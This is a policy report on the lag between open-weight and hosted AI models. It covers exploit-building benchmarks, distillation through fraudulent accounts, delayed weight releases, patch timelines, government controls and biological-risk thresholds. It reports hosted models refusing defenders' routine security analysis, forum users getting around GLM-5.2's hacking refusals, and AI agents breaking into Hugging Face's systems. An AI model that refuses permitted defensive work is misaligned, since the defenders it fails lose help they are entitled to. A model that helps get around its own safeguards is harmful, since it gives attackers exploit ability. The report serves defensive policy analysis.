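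The six-month delay applied to home users too. GPT-2 takes about 6 GB of memory at 32 bits per parameter, and the top gaming card of the time had 11 GB. Nobody had to shrink the model, so W was zero and the staged release caused the whole delay. When OpenAI published the full version, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This may mean the model was not very dangerous, and it makes GPT-2 a better test of how long a delay lasts than of what it prevents.

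GPT-3 took much longer to match. OpenAI described the 175-billion-parameter model on 28 May 2020. It offered access through an API, with a waiting list until November 2021. Meta built a model of the same size, OPT-175B, and offered the full weights to approved researchers in May 2022, 23 months after OpenAI's paper. In July 2022, 25 months after the paper, an international group of researchers released BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters, for anyone to download. BLOOM was weaker than GPT-3 on many English tests.

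Cost is the most likely reason for the difference between GPT-2 and GPT-3. Outside estimates put the computing for GPT-3 at several million dollars, which two students could not raise. Few organisations in 2020 had both the money and a reason to give the model away. OpenAI's access rules did not slow down a rival that trained its own model from public text.

Meta's LLaMA, released in February 2023, was the first model to bring GPT-3's general ability to a home computer, 33 months after GPT-3 came out. Its 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most of the benchmarks Meta reported, and at 4 bits per weight it takes less than 7 GB. Meta intended it for approved researchers, but within about a week someone had posted the files publicly.

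Publishing GPT-3's weights in 2020 probably would not have shortened this wait much. Meta made LLaMA by training a smaller model on far more text, about a trillion tokens compared with 300 billion for GPT-3, and did not train it on GPT-3's outputs. Developers learned the value of training smaller models on more text mostly from research published in 2022. Public weights might have sped up that research a little, but W would probably still have been more than two years.

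GPT-2 and GPT-3 are near the two extremes for home users. Today's models are probably in between. Like GPT-3, they are far too large for a home graphics card, but developers now routinely train small models on the outputs of large ones.

### Limits on distillation

If rivals catch up partly by training on a hosted model's answers, a provider can lengthen the lag by stopping them. Anthropic said in February 2026 that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The identity checks and monitoring that providers use against attackers also make collecting answers harder.

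Several American proposals would go further. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) describes a November 2026 report in which two committees of the US House of Representatives called for a crackdown on distillation. The leading American laboratories have also asked Congress for a safe harbour from antitrust law so that they could cooperate against distillation and theft.

It is hard to say how many months developers would add by keeping rivals from training on their models' outputs, because nobody seems to have trained the same model with and without such outputs and compared the two. Mythos Preview offers a weak test. Its restricted release made it a poor source of training data for competitors, yet GLM-5.3 matched its exploit score after four to five months. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro had about the same lag on AISI's narrow tasks behind models that any customer could query.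 But Z.ai may have trained GLM-5.3 on the outputs of other hosted models nearly as strong as Mythos Preview, so the comparison shows at most that restricting only the very best model adds little delay.

GLM-5.3's training also suggests why exploit development might be hard to protect by limiting distillation. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward as a model attempts tasks. Z.ai's own AI agents built many of the practice environments. Another agent checked that each task was solvable and graded the attempts, and Z.ai kept this agent's verdicts only if it had accepted a correct solution and rejected an unfinished one. A developer with such a system can improve its model without a stronger teacher model when software can check the result, such as whether an exploit works. Limits on distillation should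 matter more for skills that are harder to grade, such as planning a long operation.

Fear of distillation is also one reason the leading American laboratories do not release even their older models, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. The institute, a think tank that favours competition in AI, proposes that companies wanting the antitrust safe harbour should have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations. Foreign rivals might then take longer to catch up, but American companies would themselves be supplying open weights, so the lag could be shorter than it is now.

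### Holding back the weights

An open developer can lengthen the delay by waiting to release its weights. The clearest example is Z.ai's GLM-5.3. On 14 August 2026 the company announced that it would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. It wrote in the model card that cyber ability had grown "faster than we expected" as it scaled up the later stages of training.

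Z.ai released GLM-5.2 to paying subscribers on 13 June and to the public three days later, according to LatestLY. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Z.ai had published no safety framework for that model. The hold on GLM-5.3 was a change of practice, and it added about 11 days to the earlier three-day gap.

Z.ai used the time to let its security partners test the model, warn organisations about flaws in their systems, and offer to scan the code of open-source projects. On launch day, it claimed that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026).

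The hold also did not cover the smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash. While the main model's weights were still private, Z.ai published the smaller model's weights under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them. Anthropic's researchers used GLM-5.3-Flash to build a working exploit from two known flaws. An attacker who needed only that level of capability did not have to wait the two weeks.

Two weeks is about a tenth of the four-to-seven-month lag. A developer could hold a model back much longer, but a company that gives away its models to win users loses some of them each month it waits. Alibaba has now gone further than Z.ai. Ding and Anderson report that in November 2026 it launched the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. If Alibaba keeps the weights private, the model is in effect a hosted one, and there will be no open equal until another developer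 publishes one.

### Leaving the dangerous skill out

A developer can also publish the weights on time but first try to make the model worse at cyberattacks. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November 2026, and Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Ding and Anderson describe recent models from these companies as weaker at attack and better at defence.

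Developers can filter training data to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. The best evidence that this can work comes from biology. In 2025 EleutherAI, a non-profit research lab, and AISI trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on text from which they had removed material about dangerous biology. The models still lacked this knowledge after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such material, far more than it usually takes to undo refusal training. The filtering did not noticeably reduce their general abilities. But the models could use the missing information when the researchers put it in the prompt, so someone who already has the right documents can get around the filtering.

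Filtering probably works less well for cyberattacks. It can keep a set of facts out of a model, but building exploits draws on programming and logical skills that developers want their models to have. Z.ai deliberately rewarded GLM-5.3 for finding security flaws, and a cautious developer could leave that out. But the model's ability to build exploits grew as a side effect, and by more than Z.ai had intended. A developer that trains a model heavily for coding may give it some of this ability even without wanting to.

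A third party with enough computing power and suitable practice tasks could also raise a published model's attack skill by fine-tuning, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.2, even if the original developer had held that skill back. This takes far more work than removing refusals, so most individuals would be unable to do it for a while. A state or a well-funded criminal group might manage it, and could then share the improved model.

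### What governments require

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for testing frontier models before release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes the version the White House showed to companies on 4 August. Under that version, the government reviews a model for 30 days, during which the developer limits its own employees' access to the model and logs everyone who uses it. The version applies only to closed-source models and does not restrict open models after their release.

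The Straits Times reports in *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* that the White House told American companies on the same day that Chinese open-weight models would not face testing either. A voluntary American programme could hardly have covered them. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," the consultant Joseph Hoefer says in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

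Nine days later the position seemed to be changing. PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) relays a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached frontier-level ability. Nothing made public by early December 2026 appears to confirm that it did. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the framework was still unpublished in September, so outsiders cannot check what it covers. The safest assumption is that it still does not cover open weights.

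While that remains so, the review may shorten the measured lag. If a company postpones a hosted model's general release by 30 days and open developers keep to their own schedule, the time between the two releases falls by up to 30 days, although the open model arrives no sooner. For defence, the useful part of the review is the head start it gives trusted partners who use the hosted model during that time.

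In September 2026, six American companies signed a separate White House accord on internal controls and audits. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the first milestones, which include an external auditor by the end of December and a board committee meeting by the end of January 2027. None of the milestones concerns publishing weights.

The public may also find it harder to learn how long the lag is. CAISI, whose tests supplied several of the best estimates, has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

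China has more influence over the lag, because its companies make most of the leading open-weight models. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping publicly encouraged open-source AI but also asked for security and control. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance these aims. The Straits Times reported that month in *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) that officials had already met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting overseas access to their best models.

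On 16 October two Chinese ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, the draft would restrict exports of the core technology, including weights, of models that were trained on "important data" and either have at least two trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, also reports a training compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations and treats the technical thresholds as separate from the rule on data. Ding and Anderson report that the plans would also ban outright the export of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks.

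The size thresholds are a poor match for cyber risk. They would catch Kimi K3, which is weak at building exploits. They would miss the smaller GLM-5.3, which is much better at it, unless its ranking or the ban on attack tools brought it in. One-card models are further still from the limits. A common approximation for training compute is

operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

By this formula, a 27-billion-parameter model would need about 600 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations. Alibaba reported training its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion.

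The draft also exempts technology already in the public domain, and exports that involve open-source AI could get automatic licences. The controls cover the transfer of weights, which is what matters for unsupervised use, but not access through an API.

A requirement that companies register any covered export in advance took effect immediately and lasts until the final rules apply. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) interprets it as a way for Beijing to collect data before deciding what to license. DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release by 22 October, six days after the announcement, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). So far the formal requirement has delayed developers by days. The proposed ban may have had more effect, since Ding and Anderson connect it with the weaker attack abilities of the new Chinese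 models.

### When another developer publishes anyway

Anyone who wants an open-weight model with a given ability can take the first one that appears, from whichever developer. If one developer holds its weights for a time h, and a rival would publish an equal model after a time d, then

extra delay = the smaller of h and d

GLM-5.3's two-week hold probably delayed the release of a downloadable model with its exploit-building ability by the full two weeks, because no other open-weight model was close to it and d was therefore longer than two weeks. On general ability, however, Kimi K3 is level with GLM-5.3, and Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights about four weeks before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's. If Moonshot had kept K3 private forever, people who wanted a downloadable model at that general level would have waited only about a month longer.

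In an early example, Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced in June 2019 that he had built his own version of GPT-2 and would publish it on 1 July. After discussions with OpenAI and others, he decided not to. Gokaslan and Cohen published their version less than two months later, partly because so many others could do the same.

Commercial pressure makes d short. In August 2026, 60% of American requests on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Uren reports that hosted American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. A developer that stops publishing weights leaves this demand to its competitors. The House committees' report recommends that the United States build up its own supply of open models.

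A government can make several developers wait at once, which raises d for all of them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked for mandatory American reviews of both open and hosted models, which would delay American companies. Chinese licensing could delay the developers who currently lead in open-weight models. Neither measure would bind developers in other countries. If both countries acted, the lead in open-weight models would pass to the next developer elsewhere, probably some months behind.

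Even if developers all agreed to hold back, they could withhold only abilities that no published model has yet. GLM-5.3's weights are already on private disks, so anyone with a server will have at least its skill at building exploits from now on. The restrictions that Chinese developers adopted in November can delay greater skill. They may also delay the same skill from reaching a home graphics card, if fewer laboratories try to make models that small.

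## What defenders in cybersecurity achieve in a few months

The organisations that received Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 had it for 143 days before outsiders could download GLM-5.3, which is about as good at building exploits. In that time they could find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had an equal tool. Closing a flaw takes four steps: someone finds it, a programmer writes a fix, the software's maker ships the fix in an update, and the people who run the software install the update. AI has made finding flaws far faster, but the other three steps still depend mostly on people and their schedules.

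### From finding a flaw to installing the fix

Mozilla's Firefox browser is the best-documented case, because its source code is public and both Mozilla and Anthropic have described their work on it. Early in 2026, Anthropic's researchers used Claude Opus 4.6 to search Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part that runs code in web pages. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* that the model found a serious memory flaw after 20 minutes. While the researchers were checking and reporting it, the model produced fifty more inputs that crashed the program. In two weeks, this work uncovered 22 vulnerabilities. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025.

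Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic's Red Team* reports that engineers also wrote fixes quickly and began adding them to the browser's code within hours, helped by the small test case that came with each report and reproduced the fault. Most projects are slower. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that a serious flaw in the open-source software Anthropic has scanned takes two weeks to fix on average. A model can draft the fix too, but someone has to check that the flaw is gone and the program still works. Ben Asher and his colleagues built tools that test for both, but they still advise maintainers to review a model's patch as closely as one from an outside contributor.

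The fix then has to ship. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) found that, for a set of Firefox fixes from early 2026, a median of 19 days passed between the fix appearing in the public source code and the release containing it. Microsoft ships most Windows fixes once a month.

Updates are easiest to install where the process is automatic. Firefox downloads an update in the background and needs only a restart. In companies that use Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's update management service, an update typically reaches 90% of the computers in seven days, and a forced restart follows on day 11.

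Two weeks for the fix, 19 days for the release and 11 days for installation add up to 44 days. The sum is only a rough guide because the figures come from different software, but about three such cycles would fit in the 143 days. A few months are therefore enough to fix any single flaw on well-managed machines. Defenders struggle when they have thousands of flaws to fix or poorly managed machines.

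### What early access produced

Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. It had fixed 20 to 30 a month in 2025, and 60 to 70 a month in February and March 2026. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* puts the total for the previous 14 months at roughly 420.

Mythos Preview found 271 of the 423 bugs, and Firefox 150 fixed all 271. Outsiders reported 41. Mozilla found the remaining 111, roughly a third of them with Mythos Preview, a third with other models, and a third with other techniques such as fuzzing, which feeds a program unexpected input until it crashes. Mythos Preview therefore accounts for a little over 300 bugs, nearly three quarters of the total.

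Of the 271 flaws, Mozilla rated 180 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Even with a high-severity flaw, an attacker usually needs a second flaw to take over someone's computer, because Firefox confines each website to a sandbox, an isolated compartment with few privileges. The first flaw gives the attacker control inside the sandbox, and the second lets them out. Mozilla also rates flaws by the kind of crash they cause and generally doesn't test whether anyone could exploit them, because it prefers to spend that time finding and fixing more.

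It is less clear how much of this depended on having a restricted model. The 271 vulnerabilities are about twelve times the 22 that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 148, but Mozilla had meanwhile built its own system for running many copies of a model at once, each on a different file of the browser's code. The system makes the model demonstrate each suspected flaw, and fewer than 15 false alarms got through, according to Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox* (2026). Mozilla credits both the better models and the better system, and says that Opus 4.6 had already found an impressive number of unknown flaws when the system was new. Epoch AI is also unsure whether Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend in finding flaws. A defender without special access could probably have found many of the same bugs with a generally available model.

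The fixes still needed more than 100 people to contribute code, and others to sort the reports, test the fixes and manage the releases.

Mozilla's work was part of Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations. By 22 May, its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical. Several partners told Anthropic they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. These are the partners' own counts, relayed by Anthropic, which sells the model. Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed.

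Public records of disclosed flaws give a partial check. Software makers list flaws in a shared catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), usually once a fix is available. Epoch AI counted entries from 21 notable organisations, including Microsoft, Google, Apple and the Linux project. In June 2026 these organisations disclosed around 1,500 flaws of high or critical severity, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly figure from before Mythos Preview. On a separate page, Epoch AI (2026) gives about 1,550 flaws, more than three times the earlier high.

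The timing suggests that AI caused the jump, but the catalogue does not show how people found each flaw. The number of entries can also greatly understate the number of fixes, because one entry can cover many bugs. Mozilla used only three entries for 316 bugs in Firefox 150. Still, the jump is better evidence of progress than the Glasswing total, because most of these flaws had probably reached the third step, where users can install an update.

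### The queue in open-source software

Companies build their products on open-source software, and volunteers maintain much of it. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May, the model had flagged 23,019 suspected flaws and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 high or critical flaws to the maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them.

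Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of fixes. Many reports were recent, and the usual convention gives maintainers 90 days to fix a flaw before its finder publishes it. Anthropic had probably missed some fixes that maintainers made without announcing them. And maintainers were so overloaded that some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

The security writer Bruce Schneier called it weird that almost none of the flaws had been patched, and objected that Anthropic asked for trust instead of releasing details (*Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier on Security, 2026). Anthropic had a good reason to withhold details of unfixed flaws, since attackers could use them, but outsiders couldn't judge how serious the findings were without them.

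By 2 November, the count of suspected flaws had risen to 37,966. Anthropic (2026) had by then reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects and knew of fixes for 629. On 22 May, it had reported 1,596 flaws of all severities, and 97 had been fixed, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. In the 164 days between the two counts, maintainers fixed 532 flaws, or about three a day, while Anthropic reported about 21 a day. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to fix the remaining 4,458 reported flaws, even if Anthropic reported no more.

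Anthropic also cannot report flaws as fast as its models find them. It pays six outside security firms to reproduce findings before it reports them. By November, the firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 findings and judged 94.2% of those reviewed to be real flaws.

That percentage may overstate the model's performance. It includes flaws that others had already reported and flaws that the maintainers are unlikely to fix, for instance because attackers cannot normally reach the affected code. Claude also gave higher severity ratings than the maintainers did. Among the flaws in Anthropic's public ledger that both had rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3% (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used file-transfer program curl, received five findings from Mythos Preview. Three were false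 alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real vulnerability.

Garrity, whose employer VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities, also found that Anthropic's records were inconsistent. Its dashboard listed 421 fixed flaws in September, while the ledger listed 202. Even the higher figure is only 1.6% of the 26,153 suspected flaws at that point, soon after GLM-5.3's weights became public. If many of the suspected flaws are minor, fixing the dangerous ones would take much less than four years, but maintainers still have to read each report to know whether they can ignore it.

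Vulnerabilities get fixed faster when a company owns the code and pays the people who repair it. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, a code-scanning tool for businesses, customers used Opus 4.7, a generally available model, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in their own software. That is more than three times as many as open-source maintainers had fixed by November.

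Anthropic cautions that its tally of fixes also does not show how widely they have been installed. A maintainer's fix protects the companies that use the software only after they install it.

### Published fixes as a guide for attackers

A fix shows attackers where the flaw was. Anyone who has not yet installed it is then more exposed than before, because an attacker no longer has to search the whole program. The patch gap is the time between the publication of a security fix and its installation on users' machines. For open-source software it starts before there is an update to install, since the changed code is already public while the developers prepare the release. A user is in danger for part of that gap:

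time exposed = time until the user installs the fix − time an attacker needs to build an exploit from it

Attackers used to need a long time to exploit a flaw after its fix was published. WannaCry, a malicious program that spread around the world in 2017, struck 59 days after Microsoft published the fix for the flaw it used. Xiao and colleagues also cite a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, in which attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 such flaws. Someone who installed every fix within 30 days was usually safe. If attackers need only one day, the same person could be exposed for 29 days.

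As recently as March 2026, AI models were much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Anthropic's researchers spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts to get Opus 4.6 to exploit the Firefox flaws it had found. It exploited only two of the flaws, and only in a test setup without the sandbox and some other protections. Ben Asher and colleagues wrote that this gave defenders the advantage, but probably not for very long.

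By June, the delay between a published fix and a working exploit had largely gone, at least for those with access to Mythos Preview. Xiao and her colleagues gave several models 18 published fixes for Firefox's JavaScript engine and tested whether they could attack the unfixed version. Mythos Preview used the intended flaw to crash the engine in 14 of the 18 cases and built working exploits for eight. The first exploit took just under an hour, and all eight took about 12 hours. When the first was ready, the release containing the fix would still have been 18 days away. Opus 4.8, which was on general sale, built two exploits with its safeguards switched off.

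Windows was a harder test because Microsoft does not publish its source code. The researchers used 21 fixes from January and February 2026 for flaws that let an ordinary user gain full control of a computer. Mythos Preview built eight working exploits for $15,700, or about $2,000 each. No other model completed one. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview could trigger 13 of those 14, and it gained full control through one in the "unlikely" class. Administrators who use such ratings to decide which fixes can wait may postpone the wrong ones.

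These results overstate what an attacker could do with the exploits alone. The Firefox test used the JavaScript engine on its own, without the sandbox around it, and the Windows exploits work only for someone who can already run programs on the machine. A real attacker also has to choose targets, reach them and avoid detection. In June, only the approved organisations could use Mythos Preview.

In October, Epoch AI removed two of these reservations by testing GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, against the whole Firefox browser. *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026) reports that the model built attacks on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, using fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. Once a user opened a malicious web page, the attacker could read files on the computer. Each attack took the model 12 to 48 hours,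 and Epoch AI puts the cost at roughly $1,000 per release.

| Model | Target | Working exploits | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Firefox's JavaScript engine alone, 18 fixes | 8 | not given |
| Mythos Preview | Windows, 21 fixes | 8 | about $2,000 each |
| GLM-5.3 | Complete Firefox browser, 6 releases | 6 | about $1,000 each |
| GLM-5.3 | Chrome | 0 | about $100,000 in total |

In all six successes, GLM-5.3 escaped the sandbox through the same previously unpublished flaw, which it found again each time. Epoch AI reported the flaw, and Mozilla fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October. An attacker who repeated the experiment today would need a different way out of the sandbox, and the six results do not show how often the model would find one.

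The failure with Chrome shows that a well-defended program can still withstand such a model, at least at that price. But the Firefox result shows that an attacker with an open-weight model can already sometimes move faster than one of the fastest defenders in the industry.

Mozilla had been shortening its patch gap for months. By June it had moved its small updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule, and the six versions that Epoch AI tested came out in less than six weeks. Even a weekly schedule leaves attackers several days if they can build an exploit in 48 hours or less. Going faster is difficult because Mozilla has to test each change before sending it to hundreds of millions of people.

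On 29 October, Mozilla announced a plan to group some fixes by the layer of defence they belong to, so that fixes for two different layers are less often public but not yet installed at the same time. Thomas's *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps* explains that an attacker who learns of one flaw from its fix would then have to find the second with fewer clues. Mozilla already keeps some of its tests private until the fix has reached users, because a test can reveal how to trigger the flaw.

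Fast patching doesn't protect against flaws the defender doesn't know about. In one of Anthropic's sessions, researchers worked with GLM-5.3 to look for new flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine. Kumari reports that the model found several and combined them into an attack that read files from the computer of anyone who visited a malicious page. The researchers also found exploitable flaws in wireless drivers, graphics drivers and network device software.

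Other protections work even against flaws nobody has found. After outside researchers repeatedly escaped Firefox's sandbox with one kind of manipulation some years ago, Mozilla changed the browser's design to rule out all attacks of that kind. In Mozilla's logs from 2026, the AI models tried that route many times and failed every time. Programming languages that prevent common memory errors have a similar effect, but Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* concedes that the company cannot halt all other work to rewrite decades of older code. A few months of early access is enough time to fix individual flaws, but not to make most changes of this kind.

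In the same article, Mozilla argues that making flaws cheap to find will favour defenders in the end. Attackers have had an advantage because they need only one flaw that the defenders missed, and can spend months of expert work finding it. If a model can find every flaw that a human expert could, defenders can use it to find them all first. Mozilla says it has not seen a kind of flaw that people can find but Mythos Preview cannot.

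For this to work, a program must contain a limited number of flaws, and its developers must remove them faster than new code adds more. Mozilla plans to have models check each change as programmers make it, which would help with the second condition. It said in May that it had not yet found all the existing flaws in Firefox. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, says executives at some large technology companies expect to assign thousands of engineers to this work for months (Jacobs, *Mozilla uses Anthropic's Mythos to uncover 271 bugs in Firefox 150*).

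### Browsers, hospitals and abandoned servers

The fastest defenders control all four steps. A company that runs a cloud service can find a flaw in its own code, fix it and update its own servers without its customers doing anything. Browser makers need their users only to restart the browser. Other organisations have to wait for a supplier's fix and then decide when to interrupt their work to install it.

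| Software or user | Time to install a fix |
|---|---|
| Firefox on a home computer | median of 19 days from public fix to release, then a restart |
| Company computers with Windows Autopatch | 7 days to reach 90% of machines, forced restart on day 11 |
| Business software in general | many weeks or months |
| English hospitals that WannaCry infected in 2017 | more than 59 days |
| Software that nobody maintains | no fix to install |

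The hospital row gives a single historical example of what can happen when a fix is installed slowly. WannaCry disrupted about a third of the National Health Service trusts in England, which run the country's public hospitals. The infected organisations had not installed Microsoft's fix on all their machines.

Xiao and colleagues write that published flaws have done the most harm in medical devices, industrial control systems and small connected devices. Operators of these systems often have to wait for a fixed maintenance period to install updates, rely on the manufacturer for any change to the built-in software, or keep a promise not to interrupt service. An update may also require a technician on site. A programmer on the personal blog jyn.dev gives the example of an electricity grid that runs on Windows Server 2012, which a fix for the newest version of Linux would not protect. Microsoft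 ended regular support for Windows Server 2012 in 2023 and sold security updates for it only until October 2026.

The burst of repairs in 2026 has a disadvantage for such organisations, because attackers can study each fix that Mozilla or Microsoft publishes and use the flaw against machines without the update. When software makers publish three times as many serious flaws a month, an organisation that installs fixes twice a year accumulates unpatched ones three times as fast. Attackers might have found some of those flaws anyway, so publishing fixes can still be better than leaving the flaws unfixed. But early access for software makers protects a hospital only if the hospital also installs updates faster.

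Slow organisations can take some measures that don't depend on a particular fix. Anthropic points to long-standing advice from American and British government agencies to change insecure default settings, require a second proof of identity at login, and keep detailed logs to help detect intrusions. Dividing a network into separate parts also limits how far an intruder can get. An organisation with competent staff can do much of this in a few months, even if it cannot replace an old scanner or control system in that time.

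### Open models as defensive tools

Defenders can download open-weight models too. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the attack. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, concluded that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more.

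Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, calls this overstated. He thinks attackers adapt faster than defenders, because a ransomware gang (criminals who lock an organisation's files and demand payment) can change its tactics within a week and a hospital cannot. He concludes that the industry should not release dangerous abilities as open source.

Delangue and Papadatos have different defenders in mind. Hugging Face is a software company whose engineers work with AI models every day, so it could use a new one during an emergency. It was also responding to an attack in progress, which did not require thousands of customers to install anything. A hospital does not have such engineers and cannot adopt a new model as freely. Delangue's example shows that a capable organisation can benefit from an open model at once, while Papadatos's objection applies to organisations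 that need someone else to turn the model into a product and install it for them.

An open model has an advantage in an emergency because it is less likely to refuse. To analyse an attack, a defender has to show the model malicious code and ask how it works, and a hosted model may refuse because an attacker would ask the same thing. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish its cyber tests, whereas GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks. OpenAI's general model also complied with typical requests from defenders at a low rate.

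But attackers also benefit when a model complies with hacking requests. Axios reports that by June, members of Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get around GLM-5.2's refusals to help with hacking. Travis Lanham, technology chief at the security company Armadin, said the model could also help attackers adapt to each system after breaking in.

Whether open models help defenders on balance depends partly on what else those defenders could use. An organisation that can get approval for a stronger hosted model within days gains little from an open one, except privacy and independence. One that cannot get approval may have no equally useful substitute. More specialised open tools might shift the balance a little. Cisco's Antares, for example, is a family of open-weight models that look for vulnerabilities in code. But a list of flaws can be used for attacks as well as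 repairs, so specialising in finding flaws does not by itself limit a model to defence.

### Small defenders and restricted access

Project Glasswing began with about 50 partners, including some of the largest technology companies, and later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. These roughly 200 organisations are a tiny fraction of those that write or run important software. Holley warns that many open-source maintainers lack both access to the best models and the capacity to act on what the models find. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, fears that tools like Mythos Preview will widen the divide between large companies and the unpaid volunteers whose work those companies use.

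Restricted access still prevents small defenders from deciding for themselves what to scan and when. Mozilla benefited from having that choice with Firefox. It built a system around its own code, improved it in close contact with the engineers who received the results, and could switch to a new model as soon as it had access. A volunteer who receives a report from Anthropic gets a single finding, but not a system like Mozilla's.

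However, more access would not remove the main obstacle for most open-source projects, which is a shortage of maintainers' time. Their maintainers already receive more findings from Anthropic than they can deal with, and running the model themselves would add to the list. They could set their own priorities and have the model draft fixes, which might save time, but someone would still have to review each change. To ease the shortage, Anthropic has partnered with Alpha-Omega, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation, to help maintainers process reports. It also offers maintainers and contributors a separate programme, Claude for Open Source.

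Many small defenders, such as local councils and rural hospitals, buy their software rather than write it. They benefit when their suppliers have access to a strong model, but they need staff and money to install the resulting fixes. A blog post on jyn.dev supports restricted access for this reason. It proposes government grants for security engineers, especially in hospitals and local government, and legal deadlines for fixing known flaws, with public money to meet them. It criticises the American executive order on the subject as voluntary and unfunded.

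## Biological misuse, where defences take years

On well-managed computers, a fix for a software flaw can be installed about six weeks after the flaw is discovered. Nothing protects people from a new disease that quickly. A vaccine comes closest, but researchers cannot finish one for a new pathogen until they have identified it. Most biological defences therefore must be in place before an attack, and several take years to build. The lag of open-weight models is also harder to state in months for biology than for cyberattacks.

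### What developers report about hosted models

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the company's policy, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it could give a well-resourced team the very rare expertise needed to develop a novel weapon.

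In June 2026, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as a CB-1 model and judged that it did not reach CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic also placed Claude Opus 5 between the two thresholds in July, and later did the same with Mythos 5.1. MCNAIR's outside review of the Mythos 5.1 decision points out that the evidence depends heavily on labour-intensive evaluations. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of dated from May.

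Other developers use different scales, and *BioTIER* (2026), a paper on when models should refuse biological questions, collects their results. OpenAI rates GPT-5.5 "High" in biology and chemistry, which, like CB-1, concerns help for people with basic training. Google DeepMind places Gemini 3.1 Pro below its critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All of these ratings are partly precautionary. A company treats a model as CB-1 when it decides that it can no longer rule out such help, even if it hasn't shown that the help works.

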